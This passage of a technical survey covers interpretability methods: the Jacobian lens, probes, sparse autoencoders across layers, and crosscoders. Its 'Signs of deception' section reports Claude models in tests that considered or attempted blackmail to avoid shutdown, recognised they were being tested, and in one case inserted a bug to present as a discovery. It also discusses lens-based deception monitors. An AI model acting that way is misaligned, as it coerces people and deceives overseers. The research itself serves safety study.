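The tuned lens can improve early readouts by training a correction for each layer that maps its activations to the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because the correction would learn to turn an English-like state into the final Chinese word, hiding the state they were looking for.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change in an activation at one layer changes the vector after the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over positions and 1,000 texts gives one matrix J per layer:

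J = average of ∂(final vector at token t′) / ∂(activation at token t), for t′ ≥ t

probabilities = softmax(U · norm(J x))

If J were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the J-lens would be the logit lens. Suppose the layers after layer 30 usually turn direction A into direction B, and B raises the score of "spider". The logit lens would miss "spider" in an activation along A, but the J-lens would find it. The averaging separates an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to output from its effect in one particular text.

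In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. Partway through the copied sentence, the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, it gave the next piece of the word the model was copying. Each step of the calculation was easiest to read at a different depth, so the best layer depends on which step a researcher wants to see.

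The J-lens can only show concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in the past tense, "past" never appeared in the lens, though the model chose the right tense. The word did appear when the model was answering a question about when the events took place.

### The workspace layers

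Anthropic interprets the J-lens results through global workspace theory from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts brain activity we can't access, such as the activity that adjusts our posture, with thoughts we can access, such as a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. The theory holds that information becomes accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. *Verbalizable Representations* proposes that the concepts in the J-lens play a similar role in Claude, without claiming that Claude has experiences.

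Only layers from about 38% to 92% depth play this role, which would be about layers 30 to 74 in an 80-layer model. Four statistics change near the edges of this range. For example, at around 38% depth the same word starts to stay at the top of the readout over several neighbouring tokens, and near 92% the readout switches to predicting the next token.

All four statistics depend on the J-lens, so the lower edge might only mark where the lens starts to work. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model does seem to change at this depth, although earlier layers may still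 contain concepts that the lens can't read.

Depth also affected how strongly the next MLP amplified the J-lens directions. Before the workspace layers, it amplified them about as much as random directions. Within the workspace layers, the amplification rose to roughly ten times as much, then fell again near the output. This could matter for steering, which relies on later layers responding to an added direction, but the amplification was measured for a direction on its own, without the rest of the activation.

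An SAE in these layers should find much more than the J-lens. Only about 25 J-lens directions were clearly active at any moment, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Few of the SAE features that Anthropic examined were aligned with J-lens directions.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, that are always equal, and the later layers compute 3a. A probe that reads b will be perfectly accurate, but setting b to zero does not change the output.

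The residual stream makes this likely, because whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block removes it. Information last used in layers 10 to 20 may still be readable at layer 50. A probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the property, or combine simpler features in a way the model never does, as in the France and Norway example.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for neurons whose weights line up with their probes' directions. Some of these neurons predicted place or time well by themselves. In Llama 2 7B, they fixed one such neuron at different values and asked the model for the decade of a famous song, film or book. This changed the predicted decade in every case. The result is better evidence than a high R² that a model uses the information, but it covers only one neuron in the smaller model and doesn't show that the 70B model uses everything the probes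 found at layer 50.

*Verbalizable Representations* shows more directly how much readability and use can differ. Anthropic derived vectors for many concepts by comparing activations across prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. It split each vector into a part built from J-lens directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. It then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item's vector for another's before the model answered.

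| Part exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens part | 59% of trials |
| Remainder | 5% of trials |

Both changes were the same size. A probe for a sport could easily be accurate by reading the remainder, even though the remainder hardly affected the answer. The remainder may still matter for other tasks. When Anthropic suppressed the J-lens directions, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell sharply. Whether a model uses information depends on the task, so researchers need to test a probe's direction on the behaviour they care about.

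### Signs of deception

A readout of deception would be especially useful, because a model's text can't be trusted to reveal it. Anthropic applied the J-lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "threat".

These words do not show that the model was planning blackmail, since a reader of the same emails would think of blackmail too, and Sonnet 4.5 attempted it in none of 180 runs. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test. When the researchers removed the directions for such words throughout the workspace layers, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. So the model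 used the information the lens revealed, although in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 produced a closer match to deception. After failing to find a bug in some code, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before any such word appeared in the model's text.

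Case studies like these can't establish how reliable a monitor would be, because that also depends on how often it flags honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of deceptive replies but also flags 1% of honest ones, about 92% of the replies it flags will be honest. The case studies also don't identify a best layer for detecting deception, because the researchers read and changed activations across the whole range of workspace layers. The researchers also warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not involve these directions.

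### Other readout tools for Llama 3.3 70B

Outsiders can apply the J-lens to open models. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being a Llama 70B model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that the lens can produce meaningful words outside Claude. Someone would have to repeat the measurements across depth to find out whether the workspace range is also similar. The J-lens has a separate matrix for each layer, so users don't have to choose one layer in advance.

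Neuronpedia's menu for Llama 3.3 70B also lists natural language autoencoders, which it added in May 2026. These turn an activation into a written description, then try to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The description can express relationships between concepts, which a list of single words can't, but it may also contain invented details. Neuronpedia's files on Hugging Face include one for Llama 3.3 70B with "L53" in its name, which probably refers to layer 53, at 66% depth and three layers after Goodfire's choice. The name doesn't indicate why that layer was chosen, and an autoencoder at a single layer can't show whether descriptions from other layers would be better or worse.

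The third tool, added in January 2026, is the assistant axis, a single direction that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character. The menu doesn't list a layer for it. Researchers can compute a direction like this at any layer by comparing activations, so the method itself is no reason to choose a particular depth.

### Comparing the depths

The table converts the main results to layers of an 80-layer model. For models of other depths, the conversion assumes that each result would appear at the same relative depth.

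| Property | Readout | Source | Relative depth | Layers of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and dates | Linear probe | Gurnee and Tegmark | Plateau from about 50% | 40 onwards |
| Right word in English | Logit lens | Wendler and colleagues | 51–88% | 41–70 |
| Right word in Chinese | Logit lens | Wendler and colleagues | 89–100% | 71–80 |
| Text categories | Linear probe on the MLP input | Odonnat and colleagues | Best at 50–70% | 40–56 |
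| Concepts the model is ready to express | J-lens | *Verbalizable Representations* | 38–92% | 30–74 |

Layer 50 is a reasonable place to read everything in the table except the final word in the target language. The same is true of every layer from 41 to 56, including layer 53. Layer 40, the midpoint, is one layer outside this range, a difference much too small for these tests to detect. Layer 66, the equivalent of OpenAI's choice, is outside the range only because of the text categories, and it may be only slightly worse for reading those, since depth had little effect on classification from the residual stream.

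## How dictionaries differ from layer to layer

The readout tests in the last section don't use a dictionary, so they can't show whether an SAE at one layer would be better than an SAE at another. Comparing SAEs trained at every layer of the same model is a more direct test, and several groups have published sets of SAEs that make it possible. In all of these sets, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction harms predictions most at late layers. The results for reconstruction error are less consistent across sets, and a single direction in activation space can reverse the ranking of the layers.

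### The published sets

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of Gemma 2 27B. Most are for the base models, but a few are for the chat version of the 9B model. The standard dictionaries have either 16,384 latents or a larger number, which is 65,536 for the 2B model and 131,072 for the 9B model. Some layers also have dictionaries with up to a million latents.

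He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They covered four sites in each of its 32 layers:

- the residual stream after the block
- the output of attention
- the output of the MLP
- the MLP's whole computation, using a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input

Each site has one dictionary with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072. The dictionaries are TopK SAEs that He and colleagues trained on SlimPajama, a collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They allowed 4,096 active latents per token at the start and reduced the number to 50 over the first 10% of training, because otherwise some latents started to fire only about a third of the way through. After training, they replaced the fixed limit of 50 with a threshold that leaves 50 latents active on average.

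Google later released Gemma Scope 2. It provides SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

### Reconstruction at similar sparsity

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured 44 of these and other published dictionaries on the same Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of variance that some of the residual-stream dictionaries left unexplained. The early layers are at 19–27% relative depth, the middle ones at 46–50% and the late ones at 83–85%. Within each row, the dictionaries have the same width and a similar L0.

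| Model | Layers | L0 | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6, 12, 22 | 38, 42, 38 | 23% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9, 21, 35 | 114, 127, 122 | 23% | 18% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7, 13, 22 | 58, 61, 62 | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6, 16, 27 | 31, 32, 29 | 40% | 37% | 42% |

The late layer has the highest error in all four models. The error is lowest at the early layer in two models and at the middle layer in the other two. The rows can't be compared with each other because their L0 and widths differ.

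Harm to the model's predictions depends much more clearly on depth. He et al. replaced the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the loss rose. In their charts, which cover two types of SAE and both widths, the increase ranges from about 0.09 to 0.21 at layer 7, 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15, and 0.30 to 0.54 at layer 23. Even the best dictionary at layer 23 raised the loss more than the worst one at layer 7. An increase of 0.3 means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 26% on average.

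The share of variance explained was at least as high at layer 23 as at layer 7, so larger errors can't explain this. Errors at layer 7 pass through more layers, which may partly correct them. Errors at layer 23 may also fall in directions that matter more for the next token. Either way, the increase in loss depends on the layer's position as well as the dictionary's quality, so it isn't a fair way to compare dictionaries at different depths.

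Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers, shows the same pattern. With SAEs of the same size and sparsity, Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 3.25 at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23, the last layer.

When He and colleagues applied their SAEs to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, L0 and the increase in loss stayed about as low as in the base model at every layer except, again, the last. At layer 15, the loss rose by 0.09 in the chat model and 0.16 in the base model. The researchers caution that the SAE may not fit the chat model any better, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors. These results don't necessarily conflict with Goodfire's finding that such latents transferred less well to chat, because a dictionary can reconstruct chat activations accurately and still lack good latents for steering a chat model.

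### Dead latents and interpretability

Developers could also compare how many latents are dead at each layer, but this is hard to do with Llama Scope because the share at a given layer partly reflects a training target. He et al. considered about 10% inactive latents acceptable and adjusted their training with that in mind. They counted a latent as inactive if it never fired in 100,000 tokens.

The average firing rate is even less informative. With about 50 active latents per token, the average latent in a dictionary of 32,768 fires on about one token in 655 at every layer. A model could represent twice as many features at layer 15 as at layer 7 without changing this rate.

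He and colleagues also tested interpretability at layers 7, 15 and 23. They sampled 128 latents from each of six dictionaries and had GPT-4o rate how consistent each latent's activating texts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They found no significant difference in ratings between TopK SAEs and ordinary ReLU SAEs, and they did not publish a ranking of the layers. A check by hand found that about 10% of the latents had no recognisable pattern.

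A low reconstruction error can't replace such ratings. According to Delisle and Tan's summary of the *SAEBench* results, SAEs that reconstruct better at the same sparsity don't reliably do better at detecting concepts, separating them or producing latents that a language model can explain.

### What the latents respond to

Examples from several models suggest that latents respond to single tokens in early layers, to topics in the middle and to likely next words near the end. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that many latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B correspond to one token. At layer 0, the largest differences between the activations of related words mostly reflected word length. This put "Austria" and "Switzerland" far apart and hid their similarity as countries.

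At layer 12 of 26, Li and colleagues grouped latents that tend to fire in the same 256-token passages. When they asked for two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English latents split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The method used only data on when latents fired, but latents in the same group also tended to have similar directions, far more than chance would produce. This relationship also held at layer 0, but it was weaker.

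The middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B also contain latents for topics. At layer 15, He and colleagues started from a latent for harmful historical events and found latents for wars, pandemics, hurricanes and financial crises with similar directions. The larger dictionary had a latent for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller one responded to historical movements in general. A user who finds no latent for a topic at some layer may therefore need a wider dictionary rather than another layer.

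The best evidence for late layers is still OpenAI's finding that removing a latent from a late layer is more likely to change the scores of only a few next tokens. These examples come from three models, mostly one layer each, so they don't show at which layer one kind of latent replaces another.

### The shape of the dictionary

Li and colleagues also compared dictionaries by the overall arrangement of their latents. They treated each latent's direction as a point, which gives a cloud of thousands of points for every layer. They then found the perpendicular axis along which the cloud is widest, the next widest axis, and so on. If λ₁ is the variance along the widest axis, the variance along axis i roughly follows a power law:

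λ_i ≈ λ₁ × i^(−α)

The cloud is equally wide along every axis when α = 0. As α increases, a few axes account for more of the differences between latents. Li and colleagues fitted α to the 100 widest axes at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The last column of the table follows from the fitted law.

| Layer | α | Variance along axis 100, as a share of axis 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 33% |
| 12 | 0.47 | 11% |
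| 24 | 0.25 | 32% |

They tentatively suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer directions, perhaps to represent abstract concepts more efficiently. Skean and colleagues inferred a similar compression from entropy, but the evidence here comes from the directions in the dictionary. The activations themselves showed a much weaker decline from axis to axis.

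The dictionary could also have this shape without any compression in the model. Each latent counts as one point, however often it fires. If an SAE at layer 12 learned 500 closely related latents for programming, their shared direction would widen the cloud along one axis and increase α. The result would then show how the SAE divided up its latents, and only indirectly how the model stores information. Li and colleagues leave the origin of the pattern to future work.

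Their second claim about the middle layers is hard to use. They measured how strongly the points cluster by comparing the cloud's entropy with that of a smooth Gaussian cloud of the same overall shape:

clustering entropy = entropy of the Gaussian cloud − entropy of the actual cloud

By this definition, more clustering gives a higher clustering entropy. Li and colleagues write that clustering is strongest in the middle layers but that clustering entropy is lower there, and these claims contradict each other. Their printed formula for the Gaussian entropy also lacks a factor of 1/2 before the sum of the logarithms of the λ_i. This may be a misprint, but if the calculation had the same error, it would distort the comparison between layers, because the sum changes with depth.

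### How one direction distorts the error

Massive activations, the extreme values described in the section on geometry, also distort comparisons between SAEs. Because they are very large and point in nearly the same direction, that direction can account for most of the variance in a layer. The direction of greatest variance is the first principal component, or PC1.

The share of variance along PC1 depends strongly on depth. In the 12-layer Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan found that it rose from 10% after layer 0 to 59% after layer 2, stayed between 91% and 93% from layer 3 to layer 7, and fell to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it was about 4–5% at every layer.

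If w is the share of variance along PC1, the share that the SAE leaves unexplained splits into two parts:

total error = w × error along PC1 + (1 − w) × error in all other directions

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, w is 99.89%. The SAE left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained, but this added only 0.04% to the total error:

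0.0011 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004

By the usual measure, this SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. But it fails to explain a third of the variance in the other directions, which contain nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

The next table repeats the earlier comparison without PC1.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 28% | 26% |
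| Gemma 3 1B | 13% | 27% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% | 44% |

In Gemma 2 9B, the middle layer goes from the lowest error to the highest. Its error looked low because more of the variance at that layer lies along one direction that is easy to reconstruct, not because its dictionary reconstructs the content of the text better than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order stays the same because the start-of-text token is excluded both from the training of the Llama Scope SAEs and from this measurement. In a separate test of that model, excluding the first position reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

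The reversal is even larger in the Qwen Team's dictionaries, which Delisle and Tan measured at three layers of the base version of Qwen3-8B, with 50 active latents per token.

| Tokens included | Layer 7 | Layer 18 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 102% | 23% | 7% |
| Without extremely large activations | 24% | 33% | 28% |

With all tokens included, the late layer looks far better than the early one, but excluding about 0.8% of the tokens makes the early layer the best of the three. The second row, which excludes those tokens, is the fairer test of what the SAEs learned, because the Qwen Team had removed extremely large activations from the training data.

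### Latents that differ between training runs

Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Delisle and Tan trained the same SAE several times from different random starting values. They ranked its latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each latent to zero, then looked for matches in the other runs. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

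In the middle layers of five of the ten models, at least 43 of the 50 most important latents typically had no match in another run, compared with 19–27 of 50 latents picked at random.

This happens because an SAE can build one direction from many different combinations of latents. Suppose that PC1 is (1, 0) and a massive activation is (10, 0). One SAE may have a latent along (1, 0) with a strength of 10. Another may have two latents along (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), each with a strength of 10:

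10 × (0.5, 0.866) + 10 × (0.5, −0.866) = (10, 0)

Both reconstructions are perfect. With thousands of dimensions, the second SAE could learn any of infinitely many such pairs, so every run may find a different one. If a researcher removes one latent of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, −8.66) or (5, 8.66), and the model receives a large, meaningless component along the other axis. The latent then ranks as very important, though the damage comes mostly from breaking the cancellation.

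To correct for this, Delisle and Tan measure PC1, subtract it from every activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. They tested the method at three layers of Pythia 1.4B, with two training runs per layer.

| Layer | Variance along PC1 | Top 50 with a match: standard | Top 50 with a match: corrected | All latents with a match: standard | All latents with a match: corrected |
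|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% | 30% | 23% |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% | 63% | 62% |
| 23 | 11% | 96% | 92% | 65% | 64% |

Without the correction, the important latents seem by far the most reliable in the last layer. With it, they are equally reliable in the middle layer but still less reliable in the early layer. The correction doesn't make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible, so more than a third of the latents at layer 12 and more than two-thirds at layer 3 still depend on the random starting values. A researcher who compares one SAE per layer could therefore mistake some of this randomness for an effect of depth.

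The correction also frees some capacity, because in some models a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild PC1 on tokens with massive activations. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected SAE did 44% less harm to predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the improvement was only 3%, and the corrected SAE's most important latents were harder to explain. Given a description of a latent, another language model was less reliable at identifying which texts activated it (a score of 0.74 instead of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance). For an existing dictionary, a simpler remedy is to leave latents that partly align with PC1 out of the importance ranking. This worked about as well as the correction at finding latents that reappear in other runs.

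The layer-50 dictionary is probably less unstable in this way, because Goodfire's method for the 8B model adds an L1 penalty on latent strength. In the example above, the single latent has a total strength of 10 and the pair has 20, so the penalty is smaller for the single latent. Among SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95–100% of the top 50 latents had a match in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested. They did not test Goodfire's dictionaries, and Goodfire has not published a second training run for comparison.

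### Whether equal settings are fair

Layers can differ in how large their activations are and how many features are present at once. With an L1 penalty, both affect L0, the average number of active latents, so using the same settings at every layer may not isolate the effect of depth. In an early set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, L0 rose from 5 in the first layer to about 70 in the ninth. Comparing the errors of those two dictionaries would give the ninth layer the advantage of many more active latents.

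Rescaling partly solves the problem of activation size. He et al. rescaled the activations at each site to the same average length, so that one learning rate suited every site. Without rescaling, an L1 penalty would have less influence at layers with larger activations.

Neither rescaling nor fixing L0 corrects for differences between layers in the number of features per token. Suppose each token has 60 equally strong, perpendicular features at an early layer and 100 at a middle layer, and both SAEs have learned all of them perfectly. With 50 active latents, the early SAE leaves 10/60, or 17%, of the squared length unexplained, and the middle one leaves 50%. The middle layer looks much worse, although its dictionary contains more features and has no wrong ones. This could be one reason the middle layers of the Gemma models have a higher error than the early ones once PC1 is excluded.

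The benefit of a wider dictionary also varies by layer. Delisle and Tan found that going from 16,384 to 131,072 latents in Gemma 2 9B reduced the total error by 36% at layer 9, 19% at layer 21 and 25% at layer 35, even though the wider dictionaries had fewer active latents per token. Which layer looks better may therefore depend on the width.

Some results are also very sensitive to a single setting. When Delisle and Tan raised the sparsity penalty from 7 to 8 for a variant called the gated SAE in Pythia 6.9B, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 15% to 77%, while the error outside PC1 hardly changed. A difference of this size between two layers could easily come from the settings. A developer would need to train SAEs with several widths and sparsity levels at each layer, and trust a ranking of layers only if it holds across most of them.

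### Results above 30 billion parameters

The comparisons between layers in this section all come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Some larger models, including Gemma 2 27B, have dictionaries at more than one layer, and the Qwen Team's set covers every layer of a 35-billion-parameter model. But Delisle and Tan tested only one model above 30 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B, and only at layer 40. With two training runs, 56% of all latents had a match, but only 38% of the top 50 did. The correction raised that 38% to 84%. Massive activations therefore affect SAEs in a model with the same number of layers and width as Llama 3.3 70B, though less severely than in the smaller Qwen and Pythia models.

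Delisle and Tan's comparisons include no layers between about 50% and 83% depth, so they don't cover the depth that Goodfire chose, 62.5%. However, He and colleagues charted L0, explained variance and the increase in loss for all 256 of their SAEs, including those at layer 20 of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which is at exactly 62.5% depth. Lieberum and colleagues also released standard quality measures for each of their SAEs. Both sets of SAEs are public, so anyone with a single large GPU could also measure the error without PC1 at these depths.

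## Dictionaries that span several layers

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope train a separate SAE at every layer, but separate training doesn't show whether a latent at layer 15 and another at layer 16 represent the same feature. Several methods link the layers, either in one dictionary or in a chain of dictionaries. These methods remove the need to choose a single layer and give some idea of what a single-layer dictionary misses. Almost all the evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

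### One SAE for every layer

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary SAE on activations from all layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, mostly for small models from the Pythia family. Each layer's activation is a separate training example, so a 24-layer model provides 24 examples per token. A latent has the same direction at every layer but can be active at only some of them.

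With 32 active latents, these SAEs left 8–11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. They left 9% unexplained in GPT-2 small, while the layer-8 SAE described earlier left 138% unexplained at layer 10. One dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations from many layers, provided it was trained on them.

Since the residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To check, they calculated how a latent's activity on one token is divided among the layers:

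share at layer l = activation at layer l / sum of activations at all layers

The variance of the layer number under these shares is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it increases as the activity spreads out. Suppose a latent is equally active at layers 5 and 7 on one token, and at layers 15 and 17 on another. The variance is 1 for each token. With both tokens combined, the average layer is 11 and the variance is much larger:

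(36 + 16 + 16 + 36) / 4 = 26

The spread within a token is then about 4% of the latent's total variance, compared with roughly 1–10% in the real models. Over millions of tokens, however, a typical latent covered a wide range of layers. Its variance was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, and this share was generally higher in larger models.

The same latent is useful at many layers, but on any given token it is often active at only one. If Llama 3.3 70B behaves similarly, a reading at layer 50 would often miss a latent that is active a few layers earlier or later.

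The feature may persist even when its latent turns off. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents, so one that drops from 32nd to 33rd place is set to zero. The feature's direction may also change from layer to layer until another latent fits it better. To test for such changes in direction, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to map each layer's activations into the last layer's basis before training the SAE. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern hardly changed. Since the tuned lens aligns layers only as far as the final prediction requires, changing directions could still be part of the explanation.

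### Crosscoders

A crosscoder, the design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, takes a token's activations at all the chosen layers as one input. It has a single set of latents, but each latent has its own encoder weights and its own decoder direction at every layer. If a_l is the activation at layer l:

f = ReLU(sum over layers of W_enc,l a_l + b_enc)

reconstruction at layer l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

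The loss adds up the squared errors at all layers. The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the total length of its decoder directions:

loss = sum over l of ‖a_l − reconstruction at l‖² + β × sum over i of f_i × (sum over l of ‖d_i,l‖)

Here d_i,l is the direction of latent i at layer l. This direction can differ between layers, so a crosscoder identifies a feature by the tokens on which it is active rather than by one fixed direction.

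A small example shows what a dictionary spanning several layers can add. A residual stream of two numbers starts at (0, 0) and passes through blocks A and B. Each block writes half of feature X. Block A also writes its half of X for a different feature, Y.

| Feature present | A adds | Stream after A | B adds | Stream after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Y | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

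An SAE trained after block A can learn only one latent, along (1, 0), which is active for both X and Y. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, so its error doesn't show that it has merged two features. Setting this latent to zero to remove X leaves X at half strength, because block B still adds (0, 1).

A crosscoder trained on both positions can learn one latent for X, with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and another for Y, with (1, 0) and (1, −1). An SAE trained on activations after block B could also separate X from Y, but the crosscoder also shows that A's output is the first half of either feature.

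The penalty for X is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, the same as the total from two separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues chose this form partly so they could compare a crosscoder's loss directly with that of ordinary SAEs.

On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which means that the layers have a lot of structure in common. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. It also described the whole model with far fewer active latents, because separate SAEs count a persistent feature again at every layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a chain of seven such repeated steps that a cross-layer dictionary makes unnecessary.

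Most crosscoder latents had a decoder direction that was longest at one layer and shorter on either side. The decline was often gradual, and many latents had fairly long directions at most layers. Lindsey and colleagues found informally that latents peaking at a given layer resembled those of an SAE trained there. This suggests that a single-layer SAE finds the features that are strongest near its layer, but may detect those that peak elsewhere only weakly or not at all.

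A latent's direction usually changed substantially with depth, even where the latent stayed strong, so a direction from the layer-50 dictionary may not work for steering at layer 40.

Lindsey and colleagues also restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to get most of the benefit with less compute. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew, so no window size was an obvious stopping point. In that model, at least, a crosscoder covering a few layers around a chosen one would have captured only part of what the full crosscoder found.

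Steering with this kind of crosscoder is awkward. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls it acausal because it reads the same layers that it rebuilds. Calculating its latents requires running the model through all those layers, including the ones after layer 50, so changing anything at layer 50 requires a second run. Lindsey and colleagues also tried latents that read from one layer and rebuild that layer and all later ones. These avoid the problem, but it took three to four times as many to match the full crosscoder's loss.

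### Which layers a crosscoder latent depends on

A latent can have long decoder directions at many layers and still get its information from only one. In the example, the crosscoder can compute the latent for X from the stream after block B alone, with encoder weights of (1/2, 1/2) there and zero after block A. These weights give 1 for X and 0 for Y, and the decoder still writes to both positions.

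*fmxcoders* tested for this in crosscoders that cover eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models or Gemma 2 2B. The test sets one layer's input to zero and records the relative change S in a latent's activation. After repeating this for each layer:

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / largest S

The result is 1 if the latent depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. The average was about 2, but the same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder directions gave more than 7. Gradual changes in decoder length, like those Lindsey and colleagues plotted, are therefore weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. They show that a layer's activations vary with a latent, but not that the crosscoder used that layer to detect the feature.

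Standard crosscoders were also worse than single-layer SAEs at detecting known properties of texts in three of the four models, by 13–18 points on a scale of 100. *fmxcoders* builds the weights of all layers from shared components, and it randomly hides some layers' input during training while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct those layers. With the shared components alone, the crosscoder beat the single-layer SAEs by 9–17 points in all four models. Hiding each layer 5% of the time lowered the detection scores somewhat but roughly doubled functional coherence. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model judged that 3,319 of the 16,384 latents in the crosscoder with both changes represented a meaningful concept, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder.

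Latents that depended on many layers included one for US states and cities and another for supernatural beings. Those that depended on a single layer included detectors for digits and closing brackets. Concepts may therefore tend to persist across many layers.

But this training method favours features that persist across layers, because the crosscoder can still detect them when one layer is hidden. In the example, hiding the stream after block B would make X and Y impossible to tell apart, so the method would discourage a latent for X. High functional coherence is therefore better evidence that a feature persists than that several layers each built part of it. The main results also come from only one training run per model and method.

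### Removing what earlier layers predict

A crosscoder merges repeated information into one latent. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) instead subtract it, using a method that they call *ReSAE*, for residualized sparse autoencoders. They pick several layers and fit a linear map from each one to the next. They then train the SAE for the later layer only on what the map fails to predict:

r = h(later) − A h(earlier) − c

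A is a matrix and c is a vector. If X and Y are equally common in the earlier example, the best prediction of the stream after block B is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for X and (0, −1) for Y, which is exactly what block B added. The method rebuilds a full activation by adding the prediction back to the SAE's output.

In Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the maps predicted a large fraction of the variance at the later layers. In Gemma, the fraction shrank as the layers got farther apart. Ordinary SAEs at different depths must therefore use much of their capacity to represent the same information. However, some of the predicted variance may come from massive activations, which are probably easy to predict from layer to layer.

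The main test replaced the activations at several layers with SAE reconstructions in a single run of the model, so each SAE after the first received activations that earlier replacements had already altered. In Gemma 2 9B, with four to seven layers replaced, the loss rose by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74–1.09 with residualized ones. Even the smallest increase roughly halves the average probability of the correct next token, so the combined error from several layers is still large. In Pythia 1.4B, residualized SAEs did better than ordinary ones only with at least 160 active latents per layer.

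Part of the improvement may come from using more latents. An ordinary SAE overwrites the whole stream, so after the last replacement only that SAE's 160 active latents carry information forward. The residualized reconstruction at that layer also includes the reconstructions from all the earlier SAEs, for a total of up to 1,120 active latents across seven layers. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary SAE at the last layer the same total.

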